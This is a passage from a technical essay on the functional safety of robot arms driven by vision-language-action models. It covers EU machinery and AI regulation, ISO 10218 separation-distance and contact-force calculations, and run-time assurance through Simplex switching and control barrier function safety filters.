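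These additions apply to high-risk AI, so they won't reach every VLA. In April 2025 the European Commission concluded that AI in machinery is high-risk when items 5 and 6 of Part A require outside assessment. It left open whether AI is also high-risk when a maker needs a notified body only because harmonised standards are missing. In 2026 the European Union narrowed what counts as a safety function under the AI Act. The system's intended purpose must be to prevent or reduce risk, and automation or convenience alone isn't enough. A VLA that packs parts behind a conventional scanner chain will therefore probably fall outside the new requirements, including those on human oversight.

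In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) set out ETUC's objection to moving machinery to Section B. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person, with no record that would let the driver or a safety representative find out why. They argue that the move leaves protections against such cases uncertain until 2028, and that standards can't provide them, because a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but can't create one. They also note that the AI Act already contained ways to avoid duplicated work.

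Moving machinery out of Section A needn't by itself delay the protections. The Digital Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's requirements for products still in Section A to 2 August 2028, so machinery would probably have waited just as long without the move. But the Section A requirements take effect automatically on that date, while the protections for machinery now depend on the Commission writing adequate rules in time. Ståhl and Romani therefore have a stronger case when they worry about the content of those rules.

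The German machine builders' association VDMA supported the move in principle, but said during the negotiations that it would rather keep the old provisions than accept a halfway solution that caused more confusion.

### Explanation, logging and human control

Even without the delegated acts, Annex III of the Machinery Regulation sets requirements for "self-evolving" machines designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy. Several of these aren't limited to AI that ensures a safety function, so the argument about frozen weights also matters for the VLA behind the scanner. Its outcome doesn't affect who assesses the cell, but it may affect what the integrator has to show. At the April 2025 meeting, the Commission said that AI which isn't a safety feature falls outside the Regulation. This can hardly exempt a VLA-driven robot altogether, because the general requirements for control systems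 apply to any machine.

The requirement closest to explainability is about ergonomics. Where relevant, the machine has to give operators advance notice of its next action and the reason for it, in a form they can easily understand. A packing robot might project its next path onto the bench and display "moving the full box". CEN says that the Regulation's examples of communication, which include speech and gestures, aren't exhaustive. The European Union doesn't say how a maker should show that the displayed reason caused the motion, and the requirement doesn't cover explanations after an accident. A maker could plausibly satisfy it without access to the model's internal computation.

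The logging rules are more definite. The control system must be able to keep a log of interventions and of uploaded versions of safety software for five years after each upload. For software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines, it must also record data on safety-related decisions and keep them for one year. Both logs are solely for the maker to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The braking system in Ståhl and Romani's example might therefore have logged its decision, but the Regulation wouldn't give the driver or the safety representative access to that log.

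The one-year log is also limited to the safety system. In the packing cell, it would cover software in the scanner chain but not the VLA's camera images, instructions or action chunks. The machine must also collect evidence of changes to its installed software, so an investigator could learn that someone had replaced the model. To find out why the arm moved towards a worker, the investigator would need records that the integrator had chosen to keep.

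To stay under human control, a self-evolving machine must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and it must be possible to correct it at all times to keep it safe. Conventional position limits can enforce the movement space, but the task is harder to restrict because a VLA will accept almost any sentence as an instruction. An integrator could replace free text with a fixed menu of instructions, but the factory would lose some of the flexibility it bought the VLA for. The general rules also prohibit the machine and its operators from changing settings in ways that could create a hazard.

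Having a worker watch the arm all day isn't an adequate substitute, because the Regulation requires makers to avoid monitoring that demands lengthy concentration. It also treats the emergency stop as a backup to other safeguards. Makers must also deal with the psychological stress that can arise when people and machines share a space, a requirement that gives legal weight to Khan and colleagues' concern about robots that move unpredictably.

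### What the standards add

The essential requirements are mostly goals, so engineers turn to standards for technical detail. Compliance with a standard is voluntary under EU law. A maker can use another solution but must then show in the technical documentation that the solution meets the essential requirements.

The main standards for a robot cell are the two parts of ISO 10218:2025. Their requirements for stopping and for limiting speed and contact force concern what the robot and the cell do, so an engineer can apply them regardless of what produces the robot's commands. They are much less useful for a learned safety function, because the software methods in ISO 13849-1 depend on a written specification. In April 2025, two months after ISO published the revision, the representative of the European standards bodies told the Commission's expert group that he knew of no machinery committee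 working specifically on AI. He thought this might be because few machines seemed to use AI for safety.

ISO/TR 22100-5, an older technical report on machine learning in machinery that CEN (2022) also adopted, explains how to apply the usual risk assessment to machines that learn within specified limits. One of its examples is a packaging robot. The report excludes safety sensors and other safety-related controls that use AI, so an integrator could use it for a VLA behind a scanner chain but not for a learned hand detector. For the detector, the integrator has only the guidance in ISO/IEC TR 5469 until ISO/IEC finishes TS 22440.

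The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies for standards on AI-powered safety features. The standards bodies have also been reviewing about 670 existing machinery standards so that the Commission can list them again under the new Regulation. The Commission plans to attach restrictions where an old standard doesn't cover a new requirement, such as one on AI safety. An integrator could then comply fully with a listed standard and still have no presumption of conformity for the AI. Before relying on ISO 10218, the integrator needs to check which edition the Commission has listed and with what restrictions.

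In the United States, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 adopts the revised ISO 10218 as the national standard, so it has the same strengths and difficulty with learned safety functions. It does not include the EU's system of notified bodies. American employers have a general legal duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards, and a standard like this is useful evidence of what a careful employer would do.

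Humanoids can fall when they lose power, so two requirements of the Machinery Regulation matter especially for them. An emergency stop must not create additional risks, and machinery must be stable enough to avoid falling over. ISO is drafting ISO 25785-1 for robots that need active control to stay upright. While it remains a draft, a maker has to argue from the risk assessment that the robot can stop without falling on someone.

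### What a certificate covers

The CE mark on a VLA-driven robot may mean only that its maker has declared the robot compliant. If the robot relies on conventional safeguards, CE marking does not require a notified body to examine the model.

Some machines and safety components have certificates from notified bodies under the old directive, and these remain valid until they expire. They are weak evidence about AI, because the Commission said that the directive doesn't cover AI-based software. If such a product now needs assessment for AI, its maker can get a supplementary certificate, which may cover AI safety, cybersecurity or both. A buyer should check each certificate's scope as well as its expiry date.

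A new certificate under item 6 will also have a narrow scope. If a humanoid uses a learned person detector to trigger its stop and a VLA to choose its movements, the compulsory assessment covers the detector. It doesn't check whether the VLA will hold a tool safely or follow an instruction correctly, unless the maker relies on the VLA for a safety function.

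## Limits on speed, distance and contact force

An integrator who uses conventional safeguards with a VLA still has to decide when those safeguards should slow or stop the arm. ISO 10218-2 gives a minimum distance for speed and separation monitoring (SSM) and limits on contact force and pressure for power and force limiting (PFL). Both apply regardless of what produces the arm's commands.

Until 2025 the details were in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the old and new documents in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* and report that the distance formula for SSM is now in a binding annex of ISO 10218-2. The contact limits for PFL are in an informative annex, but the main text refers to them, and integrators must measure force and pressure in the finished application.

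### Stopping before a person arrives

When a worker walks towards a moving arm, the safety system needs a moment to react, and both keep moving in the meantime. The arm then brakes while the worker keeps walking. The protective separation distance $S_p$ has to cover all of this movement, plus any errors in measuring it. Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, set out the specification's formula as a sum:

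$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

Here $S_h$ is how far the person travels before the robot arm stops, $S_r$ is how far the robot arm travels during the reaction time, and $S_s$ is its braking distance. $C$ is how far a person's hand or arm can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ are the uncertainties in the positions of the person and the robot.

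For a person approaching at speed $v_h$ and an arm approaching at speed $v_r$, with reaction time $T_r$ and constant braking $a$, the first three terms are

$$S_h = v_h\left(T_r + \frac{v_r}{a}\right), \qquad S_r = v_r T_r, \qquad S_s = \frac{v_r^2}{2a}.$$

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, used a human speed of 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.15 s, braking of 2.5 m/s² and an allowance of 0.25 m for a UR10e arm. The allowance can stand for the last three terms of the sum. An arm approaching at 1.0 m/s takes 0.4 s to brake, so it needs

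$$0.88 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.25 = 1.48 \text{ m}.$$

The worker's movement makes up more than half of this distance, so a shorter reaction time or stronger brakes help largely by giving the worker less time to walk before the robot stops.

A safety controller usually needs the answer the other way round: given the present distance $d$, how fast may the arm approach? With $C$ now standing for the whole allowance, solving for the speed gives

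$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (aT_r)^2 + 2a(d-C)} - aT_r - v_h.$$

At 1.0 m, the permitted speed is 0.56 m/s. It falls to zero at 0.49 m, because the worker can cover 0.24 m during the reaction time and the allowance accounts for the rest. Parma and colleagues also build a control barrier function from the same stopping calculation.

The required distance depends considerably on the assumed human speed. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives 1.6 m/s as the value to use when the cell doesn't measure how fast people are moving. This is a walking speed, and a hand can move faster. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) cites 2.0 m/s in any direction from ISO 13855, a standard on where to place safeguards. The paper uses motion prediction to reduce the required distance.

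| Assumed human speed | Distance needed by an arm moving at 1.0 m/s | Permitted arm speed at 1.0 m | Distance at which the arm must be still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 m/s | 1.48 m | 0.56 m/s | 0.49 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 1.70 m | 0.43 m/s | 0.55 m |

Many cells use a simpler rule. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a laser scanner with an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The arm stops when someone enters the protective field and runs at full speed when the warning field is clear. When someone is only in the warning field, the arm's speed varies linearly with their distance. With boundaries at 0.49 m and 1.48 m, this rule allows 0.52 m/s at 1.0 m, slightly less than the formula does. The rule is more conservative than the formula everywhere between these boundaries, because the formula's speed curve lies above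 the rule's straight line.

### How a VLA changes the distance

A VLA can change the inputs to the formula. If it picks up a heavy box and the arm then brakes at only 2.0 m/s², the required distance rises from 1.48 m to 1.69 m. If a new action chunk makes the arm speed up at 2.5 m/s² during the reaction time, the distance rises to 1.93 m. The integrator should therefore calculate the distance using the heaviest permitted load and the highest speed the safety controller allows, even if the arm is moving slowly.

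The required separation also depends on the arm's reach. In an ordinary cell, an engineer can draw the scanner's field around the programmed path. A VLA may extend the arm in any direction, so the field has to start at the edge of the space the safety controller allows the arm to enter. In the 2019 experiments by Svarny and colleagues, the required distance between a person and the nearest moving part of a KUKA arm was 1.17 m. Measured from the robot's base, it was 1.97 m, because the arm could reach 0.8 m.

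These distances also assume that the scanner chain stops the robot. If the VLA had to detect the worker instead, and carried out half a second of previously generated actions before responding, the distance in the worked example would be 2.39 m even if the VLA never missed anyone.

At a packing bench, a worker leaning in to straighten a part is often less than half a metre from the arm. Speed and separation monitoring alone would keep the arm still for much of the shift. Svarny and colleagues avoided this by combining it with power and force limiting. Their arm moved at up to 1 m/s when nobody was near, slowed to 0.42 m/s as someone approached, and stopped only if the person's head came within about 0.6 m. This was the fastest collaborative arrangement they tried, but it relied on a depth camera and pose-estimation software that weren't safety-rated.

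### How hard the arm may touch someone

Power and force limiting (PFL) distinguishes two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the arm traps part of the body against something, such as the bench. In transient contact, the arm strikes a part of the body that is free to recoil. For the back of the hand, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives the limits as 280 newtons (N) during the first half second and 140 N after that. A force of 140 N is roughly the weight of 14 kg.

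Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace these limits mainly to a study at the University of Mainz. Researchers there tested 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and measured the pressure at which slow, sustained contact began to hurt. Because tissue tolerates a short load better than a long one, ISO/TS 15066 doubles the resulting limits for transient contact, except on the skull, forehead and face. The 2025 standard keeps the same values.

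The limits mark the onset of pain, which leaves some margin before injury. But they come from a small sample of healthy people, and according to the specification, new data may change them. Contact with the head needs particular caution. Svarny and colleagues read the specification as ruling out any contact between a moving robot and the head, and Hartmann and colleagues note that the new standard requires a specific risk assessment for contact with the head or face.

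### Turning a force limit into a speed limit

A safety controller can limit a robot's speed more easily than it can limit the force of a future collision. ISO/TS 15066 converts force limits into speed limits with a simple model that treats the robot as a mass $m_R$, the body part as a mass $m_H$, and the soft tissue between them as a spring of stiffness $k$.

Zanella and colleagues derive the speed limit from the moment of greatest compression. The robot arrives at speed $v$ and meets a hand at rest. The spring slows the robot and pushes the hand until both move at the same speed, which conservation of momentum gives as $m_R v/(m_R+m_H)$. The force is greatest at this moment. The two masses now have less kinetic energy than the robot brought with it, and the spring holds the difference:

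$$\frac{1}{2}\mu v^2 = \frac{F^2}{2k}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R m_H}{m_R + m_H}.$$

Setting the force to its limit $F_{\max}$ gives

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}.$$

Whether the hand bounces off afterwards makes no difference, because the peak force has already passed.

Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, list the specification's values for a hand as 0.6 kg and 75,000 N/m. For a UR10e arm without a payload they use 10.87 kg, half the mass of its moving parts. The combined mass $\mu$ is then 0.57 kg, and the transient limit of 280 N allows

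$$v_{\max} = \frac{280}{\sqrt{0.57 \times 75{,}000}} \approx 1.36 \text{ m/s}.$$

Their own table gives a slightly lower figure, 1.25 m/s.

If the hand is lying on the bench, it can't recoil, so the model treats it as infinitely heavy and $\mu$ becomes the full 10.87 kg. With the quasi-static limit of 140 N, the permitted speed is 0.16 m/s, almost nine times lower than when the hand can recoil.

It isn't always clear whether the limit for quasi-static or transient contact applies. Many collaborative arms back away after a collision, so they may trap a hand for only a fraction of a second. The hand can't recoil, which suggests quasi-static contact, but the contact is short, which suggests transient contact. Kirschner and colleagues quote industry guidance that treats a contact of up to half a second as transient if the person can withdraw afterwards. An integrator who follows this guidance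 and uses the mass of a free hand could let the arm strike a trapped hand at well over 1 m/s. Kirschner and colleagues didn't test this because they expected the force to exceed the 500 N limit of their measuring device.

Kirschner and colleagues also tested the more cautious assumption of an infinitely heavy hand, at speeds for which the formula predicted 280 N. A Techman TM5 arm produced 427 N in one position, and the UR10e produced 316 N in one position and 230 N in another. For contact with a person's back, the formula mostly predicted too much force. Kirschner and colleagues point out that the force also depends on how quickly the robot detects the contact and brakes, which the formula leaves out. The formula is therefore useful for choosing a first test speed, but not for approving a cell without measurements. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*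 (2024) adds that heavy robots exceed the force limits under the standard's basic method.

### Hazards outside the formulas

The contact limits apply only to blunt surfaces. Zanella and colleagues observe that a needle and a foam ball can deliver the same energy with very different results, and ISO/TS 15066 advises against sharp contact in all cases. Neither formula includes temperature, so a hot bolt can burn a hand even when the contact force is well below the limit.

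The quasi-static limit caps the force on a trapped hand, but stopping the arm doesn't release the hand, so the worker also needs a way to get free. Zanella and colleagues note that existing standards don't address the strain from prolonged or repeated contact, such as when a person and a robot carry an object together.

A dropped part can do far more damage than a permitted collision. In the hand example, the tissue absorbs about half a joule at the 280 N limit. A 2 kg part that falls one metre hits a foot with about 20 joules. If the gripper lets go at that height while moving sideways at 1.0 m/s, the part lands about 45 cm further on, and the separation formula has no term for its flight. A gripper that keeps its hold during a power failure helps, but not if the VLA picked the part up by a slippery edge.

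People can also hurt themselves by reacting to the robot. In *Expectable Motion Unit*, Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021) had 29 people solve a quiz on a tablet while a robot arm repeatedly approached them. Two observers checked the videos for signs of startle or surprise, such as a jerking shoulder or a frozen hand. These signs were much more common on the first approach than on later ones.

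The researchers then limited the arm's speed according to its distance from the person, aiming to keep such reactions below 15%, and tested the limit on 11 people. It worked at most distances, but at the closest one, where the arm moved at just 3 cm/s, one observer counted reactions in 25% of cases and the other in 50%. Slowing the arm may therefore not stop a worker from jerking a hand into a nearby tool. If people are calmer because they have learned what to expect, a VLA that takes a different path each time could make the problem worse.

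### When the model chooses the grasp and the path

An engineer normally assesses contact for a particular tool, workpiece and path. A VLA can change the workpiece or the path without anyone editing a program, and either change can invalidate the assessment even if the arm's speed stays the same.

Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020), in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, drove two robot arms down onto a measuring device more than 400 times each. At the same speed, the force varied by more than 100% across the workspace and tended to be higher close to the base and low down. For an impact at 0.25 m/s, 14 cm above the level of the base, the formula they fitted to the UR10e measurements predicts 228 N at 89 cm from the base and 332 N at 70 cm. The transient limit for a hand is 280 N, so an engineer who measured only the outer position would find the force well below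 the limit, but a VLA that brought the part down 19 cm closer to the base would exceed it.

The grasp matters because the body also has pressure limits. Svarny and colleagues (2019) calculated that a KUKA arm could strike someone's chest at 0.50 m/s if the contact area was at least 1 cm². If the VLA turned a metal part so that a corner with a quarter of that area would hit first, the same pressure limit would allow only 0.125 m/s. The corner might also count as sharp, in which case no speed would be acceptable.

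The robot's path determines which part of the body it could hit. Zanella and colleagues calculated that a lighter Franka arm could move at about 0.9 m/s where it might hit the chest, but only 0.15 m/s where it might hit the face, or 0.10 m/s if the head could be trapped. A speed that looked safe at chest height may be far too fast once the VLA lifts the part over a worker's bent head.

Measuring every combination of part and grasp would take too long. In the hand and back tests, Kirschner and colleagues estimated that measuring three contact points and two body parts takes about 5.2 hours, and that the integrator has to repeat the work whenever the cell changes. At 5.2 hours per combination, six kinds of part, each held in four ways, would take about 125 hours. The VLA could still use a grasp that had not been measured, and retraining could change all of its grasps.

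Assessing the worst motion the cell allows is more practical than assessing the motions the VLA usually makes. The safety controller can cap the arm's speed and keep the arm away from head height and the area near its base. With a blunt gripper and a fixed list of permitted parts, the engineer can then remove places where a hand could get trapped and measure the force at the worst remaining points. The assessment then holds for any path and grasp within those bounds. However, the arm may have to move slowly. If the UR10e in the example could still trap a hand against the bench, it would have to move at 0.16 m/s or less, taking more than six seconds to cross a metre.

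## Controllers that check or replace the model's commands

The scanner chain in the packing cell does not monitor the VLA's commands and can only slow or stop the arm. Run-time assurance can intervene before a command reaches the drives.

### A trusted backup behind an untrusted controller

The basic pattern is called Simplex and comes from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) presented it in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* as a way to change a control system's software safely while the system is running. Crenshaw (2008) describes it more broadly as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

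Simplex has four parts. An untrusted controller proposes a command. A simple, verified backup controller always has another command ready. A monitor predicts whether the proposed command would leave the system in a safe state, and a switching rule determines which command goes to the motors. In the packing cell, the VLA would be the untrusted controller, and the backup could brake every joint.

The untrusted controller can also be a person. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out during a hard turn in May 2016. The aircraft went into a dive, and its ground collision avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system did this without a model of the pilot, just as a Simplex monitor can work without a model of the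 VLA.

Simplex is sound only if it switches to the backup controller while the backup can still reach safety. Suppose the arm is moving at 1.0 m/s towards a fixed boundary in front of the worker and can brake at 2.5 m/s², so it needs 0.20 m to stop. If the monitor waits until the arm is 0.15 m from the boundary, the arm won't have violated any constraint yet, but it will cross the boundary at 0.5 m/s even under full braking. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that violates no constraint now, from the smaller safe set, which contains the states from which the system can continue to satisfy the constraints. The monitor has to switch before the system leaves the safe set.

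The monitor can do this by predicting one step ahead. Suppose it checks a command every 20 milliseconds, the arm is 0.25 m from the boundary and the VLA keeps commanding 1.0 m/s. The monitor accepts two commands, which bring the arm to 0.21 m. The third would bring it to 0.19 m, too close to stop in time, so the backup brakes instead and the arm stops 1 cm from the boundary.

An engineer can write down the safe set in advance for motion along one straight line, but this may be too hard for an arm with six or seven joints. The monitor can instead simulate the backup stop from the predicted next state and accept the command only if that stop stays within the rules. Simulation handles a changing workspace better, but Hobbs and colleagues point out that the prediction becomes more sensitive to noise as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

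The designer also has to decide when the VLA gets control back. If it regains control as soon as the state is safe again, the arm may switch between braking and moving many times a second, which wears out its drives. The designer can instead keep the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as the worker stepping away or an operator pressing reset, but production then loses more time at each intervention.

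### The aviation standard

The standards organisation ASTM published the first standard for this approach, F3269, in 2017. The current edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM wrote it with unmanned aircraft in mind, so following it gives an integrator no presumption of conformity for a robot cell, but its rules transfer easily to one.

Run-time assurance requires the designer to define two limits. The first is a set of bounds that the system must stay within, because leaving them means the run-time assurance has failed. The second is a trigger threshold inside those bounds, at which the monitor hands control to the backup. In the arm example, the bound is the fixed boundary, and the arm reaches the threshold when its remaining distance to the boundary equals its braking distance plus a margin. When setting the threshold, the designer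 has to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

The designer must also work out where the protection applies. ASTM calls this the coverage and defines it as

$$D_{\text{RTA}} = \left(\bigcup_i D_{\text{RF}_i}\right) \cap \left(\bigcup_j D_{\text{M}_j}\right),$$

where each $D_{\text{RF}_i}$ is the set of operating points at which a particular backup can keep the system safe, and each $D_{\text{M}_j}$ is the set at which a particular monitor can detect misbehaviour. Both must be available. An arm may be able to brake anywhere in its workspace, but if the monitor's sensor has no view behind a stack of cartons, that area lies outside the coverage and the designer has to keep the arm out of it.

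According to *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and other members of the standard's working group, the monitor, the switch and the backup need the same assurance level that the untrusted function would otherwise have needed. For the packing cell, this suggests that all three parts need PL d and the VLA needs no rating. The monitor also has to check data from an unassured source before using it, so it can't rely on the VLA's unchecked estimate of where the worker's hand is.

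ASTM intends the 2021 edition to let manufacturers upgrade the untrusted function after certification with minimal rework. This would suit a VLA that its maker retrains often, although the integrator would still have to check how often each new version triggers the backup. ASTM also advises against using run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed controller. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using it at all where a simple controller could do the job, because run-time assurance adds parts that can fail.

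### From switching to the smallest correction

A Simplex backup either takes over completely or does nothing, whereas a safety filter makes the smallest change to the model's command that keeps the arm in the safe set. Engineers usually build a safety filter with a control barrier function (CBF), a function $h$ of the robot's state that is non-negative exactly when the state is safe.

Let $d$ be the arm's distance from the boundary, $v$ its speed towards it and $u$ the commanded acceleration in that direction. Then $\dot d = -v$ and $\dot v = u$. The obvious choice, $h = d$, doesn't work, because its rate of change is $-v$ and the command $u$ doesn't appear in it. The filter would have nothing to adjust. Subtracting the braking distance solves this:

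$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}, \qquad \dot h = -v\left(1 + \frac{u}{a}\right),$$

where $a$ is the strongest braking available. The arm can stop in time exactly when $h \ge 0$.

To keep $h$ from becoming negative, it would be enough to forbid it from falling once it reaches zero. A filter built that way would do nothing until the last moment, so the usual condition limits how fast $h$ may fall everywhere:

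$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h.$$

The constant $\gamma$ is positive. Under this condition $h$ can't shrink faster than $h(0)e^{-\gamma t}$, which gets closer and closer to zero but never reaches it. Inserting $\dot h$ and solving for the command gives, for an arm moving towards the boundary,

$$u \le a\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right).$$

The filter then looks for the permitted command nearest to the one the VLA asked for:

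$$\min_u\ (u - u_{\text{VLA}})^2 \quad \text{subject to the condition above.}$$

In one dimension, this means taking the smaller of the requested acceleration and the limit. For a whole arm, $u$ contains an acceleration for each joint, and each constraint adds an inequality. In every control cycle, a solver finds the answer to this quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly.

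The table shows what the filter does when the arm is moving at 1.0 m/s, can brake at 2.5 m/s² and receives a request to accelerate at 1.0 m/s².

| Distance to boundary | $h$ | Command sent, $\gamma = 2$ per second | Command sent, $\gamma = 5$ per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0.80 m | +1.0 m/s² | +1.0 m/s² |
| 0.7 m | 0.50 m | 0 | +1.0 m/s² |
| 0.5 m | 0.30 m | −1.0 m/s² | +1.0 m/s² |
| 0.3 m | 0.10 m | −2.0 m/s² | −1.25 m/s² |
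| 0.2 m | 0 | −2.5 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² |

A larger $\gamma$ lets the VLA keep control for longer, but the arm must then brake harder. At the edge of the safe set, both settings require exactly the arm's maximum braking, so the filter can always find a permitted command if the arm starts inside the safe set.

Hobbs and colleagues simulated Simplex and CBF versions on this kind of one-dimensional problem. Both kept the system within similar regions, but the CBF versions intervened more gradually and were slightly more conservative.

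### Where the guarantee breaks

The proof that $h$ stays non-negative holds only if the arm moves as the equations predict, and a real arm may not. If the arm is carrying a heavy box and can brake at only 2.0 m/s², it needs 0.25 m to stop from 1.0 m/s. At 0.20 m from the boundary, the filter, which assumes stronger braking, still calculates that the arm is just safe, but the arm crosses the boundary at 0.45 m/s. A designer can allow for such errors by requiring the condition to hold for every value in a stated range, which here means calculating with the weakest braking. The filter then restricts the arm's motion more, even when the gripper is empty.

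Delay has a similar effect. If 0.1 seconds pass between the measurement and the start of braking, an arm at the edge of the safe set travels another 10 cm and crosses the boundary at 0.71 m/s. Subtracting the distance covered during the delay from $h$ corrects for this, and the separation formula treats reaction time the same way.

A filter also relies on the position it receives. In *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, Or (2026), who runs a company called STATE16, notes that a CBF doesn't by itself decide whether the estimate of the robot's surroundings is valid. The paper gives the example of a warehouse robot that needs 0.95 m to stop, including a margin. If something blocks part of its view and only 0.8 m of the space ahead is reliably clear, the robot should slow down or stop, but a filter working from an old map would let it carry on.

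Sometimes no permitted command exists. In the example, if a disturbance leaves the arm at 0.15 m while it is still moving at 1.0 m/s, the condition with $\gamma = 2$ requires braking at 2.75 m/s², which is more than the arm can achieve. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) is one of several works that build actuator limits into the filter from the start, using a backup controller to define the safe set. But there may still be no permitted command if a worker walks towards an arm that has already stopped, or if two people approach from opposite sides. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller ready for when the optimisation has no solution.

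The backup itself can do harm. The requirements for the F-16 system rank "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and the system doesn't activate during aerial refuelling. A robot designer faces the same problem when the arm and a worker are holding opposite ends of a part, because a sudden retreat could pull the worker off balance.

### A barrier function for speed and separation monitoring

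Parma and colleagues applied a CBF to speed and separation monitoring, where the boundary is a moving person. Their function is

$$h = d_{\min} - C,$$

where $C$ is the allowance of 0.25 m and $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance they predict between a point on the person and a point on the arm if the arm begins to stop now. The prediction treats the arm's reaction time and braking as the separation formula does, but it assumes that the person keeps the acceleration the sensors have just measured. The controller repeats the calculation 500 times a second for every relevant pair of points.

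Using measured movement instead of an assumed speed lets the arm approach much faster when a worker is close but still. With an assumed human speed of 1.6 m/s, the standard formula allows an arm 0.50 m away to approach at only about 0.01 m/s. If the worker is standing still and is predicted to stay still, $h$ remains non-negative at approach speeds up to 0.80 m/s.

The researchers built two controllers around this function. Method I is a safety filter that tracks the planned motion as closely as the CBF allows but may leave the path to get away from a person. Method II can also slow the arm's progress along the path, and it confines the arm to a "tube" around that path. The baseline controller uses the standard speed formula and can only slow or stop the arm. In simulation, all three carried out the same pick-and-place task for 15,000 seconds (just over four hours) with the same recording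 of human movement.

| | Baseline | Method I | Method II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laps completed | 41 | 994 | 789 |
| Waypoints reached | 100% | 62.91% | 92.91% |
| Average speed factor (1 is full speed) | 0.15 | not applicable | 0.81 |

Method I was the fastest but missed more than a third of its waypoints, and its detours took the arm into the operator's workspace. In a packing task, a missed waypoint may mean a part is left on the table. Method II reached enough waypoints for about 733 full laps, and Method I reached enough for about 625.

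The baseline's 41 laps are harder to interpret. If progress were proportional to the speed factor, the baseline's average of 0.15, compared with 0.81, should have given it about 146 laps. Parma and colleagues don't explain the difference. Part of the gain over the baseline also comes from measuring the person's movement, which a controller could do without a CBF. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the complete system than for the CBF itself.

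Method II also stayed closer to the path. In simulation, its mean error was about 1.4 cm, 63% lower than Method I's error of about 3.8 cm. On a real UR10e arm mounted on the ceiling, its error was 1.1 cm, about 51% lower than Method I's 2.3 cm.

#### When the solver has no answer

If the optimisation in Method II has no solution, the controller brakes as hard as the motors allow and stops progress along the path. If the arm has already left the tube, the controller temporarily widens the tube, then does not let it widen again until the arm is back within the normal width.

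If the solver runs out of time, the controller repeats the previous command. This happened in 0.0004% of control cycles, or about seven times an hour at 500 cycles a second. Holding a command for 2 milliseconds rarely matters, but several overruns in a row could matter if the arm were accelerating towards someone. The solver ran in Python on a desktop processor, so nothing about the test platform rules out such a run of overruns to the standard of PL d.

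#### People who change their minds

Parma and colleagues conclude that their framework mathematically guarantees safety, but in their recordings from the real arm, $h$ was sometimes negative while the arm was still moving towards the person. They explain that $h$ had fallen faster than the arm could reverse, and that the arm was already braking or turning away. The guarantee therefore depends on the person moving roughly as predicted.

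The assumption of constant acceleration is weakest for someone who is standing still and then reaches out. If the worker 0.50 m from an arm approaching at 0.80 m/s suddenly moves a hand towards it at 1.6 m/s, and the arm takes its full reaction time before braking, they meet after about 0.2 seconds, with the arm still moving at 0.65 m/s. Parma and colleagues expect the 0.25 m allowance to cover such changes and constant updates to the prediction to limit the error. Here the allowance is too small, and the updates can't help much because this calculation already assumes that the arm begins to react immediately. The researchers suggest increasing $C$, which would give up some of the extra speed.

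A separate difficulty is that the paper states no safety rating for the sensor setup used in the tests. A ZED 2 stereo camera located 18 points on the body, and an Inxpect X-300 radar checked the operator's position. The paper does point to a 2022 specification for vision-based protective devices and to certified tracking systems now coming onto the market.

Even a certified position might not be enough, because the controller also needs acceleration. If a camera takes 30 images a second and each position is wrong by up to 1 mm, an acceleration calculated from three successive images could be wrong by 3.6 m/s², which is more than the arm's own braking deceleration. Smoothing the data reduces this error but adds delay. For now, an integrator could use Method II to keep the arm productive and rely on a conventional scanner chain underneath for the safety rating. That chain would need a larger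 separation distance, so the cell would lose some of the laps that the prediction gained.

### Proving that the monitor is right

If the safety argument depends on the monitor, someone has to show that the monitor itself is correct. Hobbs and colleagues call this the question of "who checks the checker". One answer is to keep the monitor simple enough that a computer can check a proof of its correctness.

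Rashid (2026), in *LeanSafeHRC*, wrote such a monitor in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs. The monitor receives the distance to the person, the robot's speed, the contact force, whether a person is present, an emergency signal and the robot's operating mode. It compares the measurements with limits set by the engineer and assigns one of four risk levels. Each level leads to one action:

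| Risk level | Action |
|---|---|
| Safe | Continue |
| Warning | Reduce speed |
| Danger | Protective stop |
| Emergency | Emergency stop |

Distance sets the initial level, and other problems can only raise it. For instance, excessive force triggers a protective stop even if the measured distance is safe.

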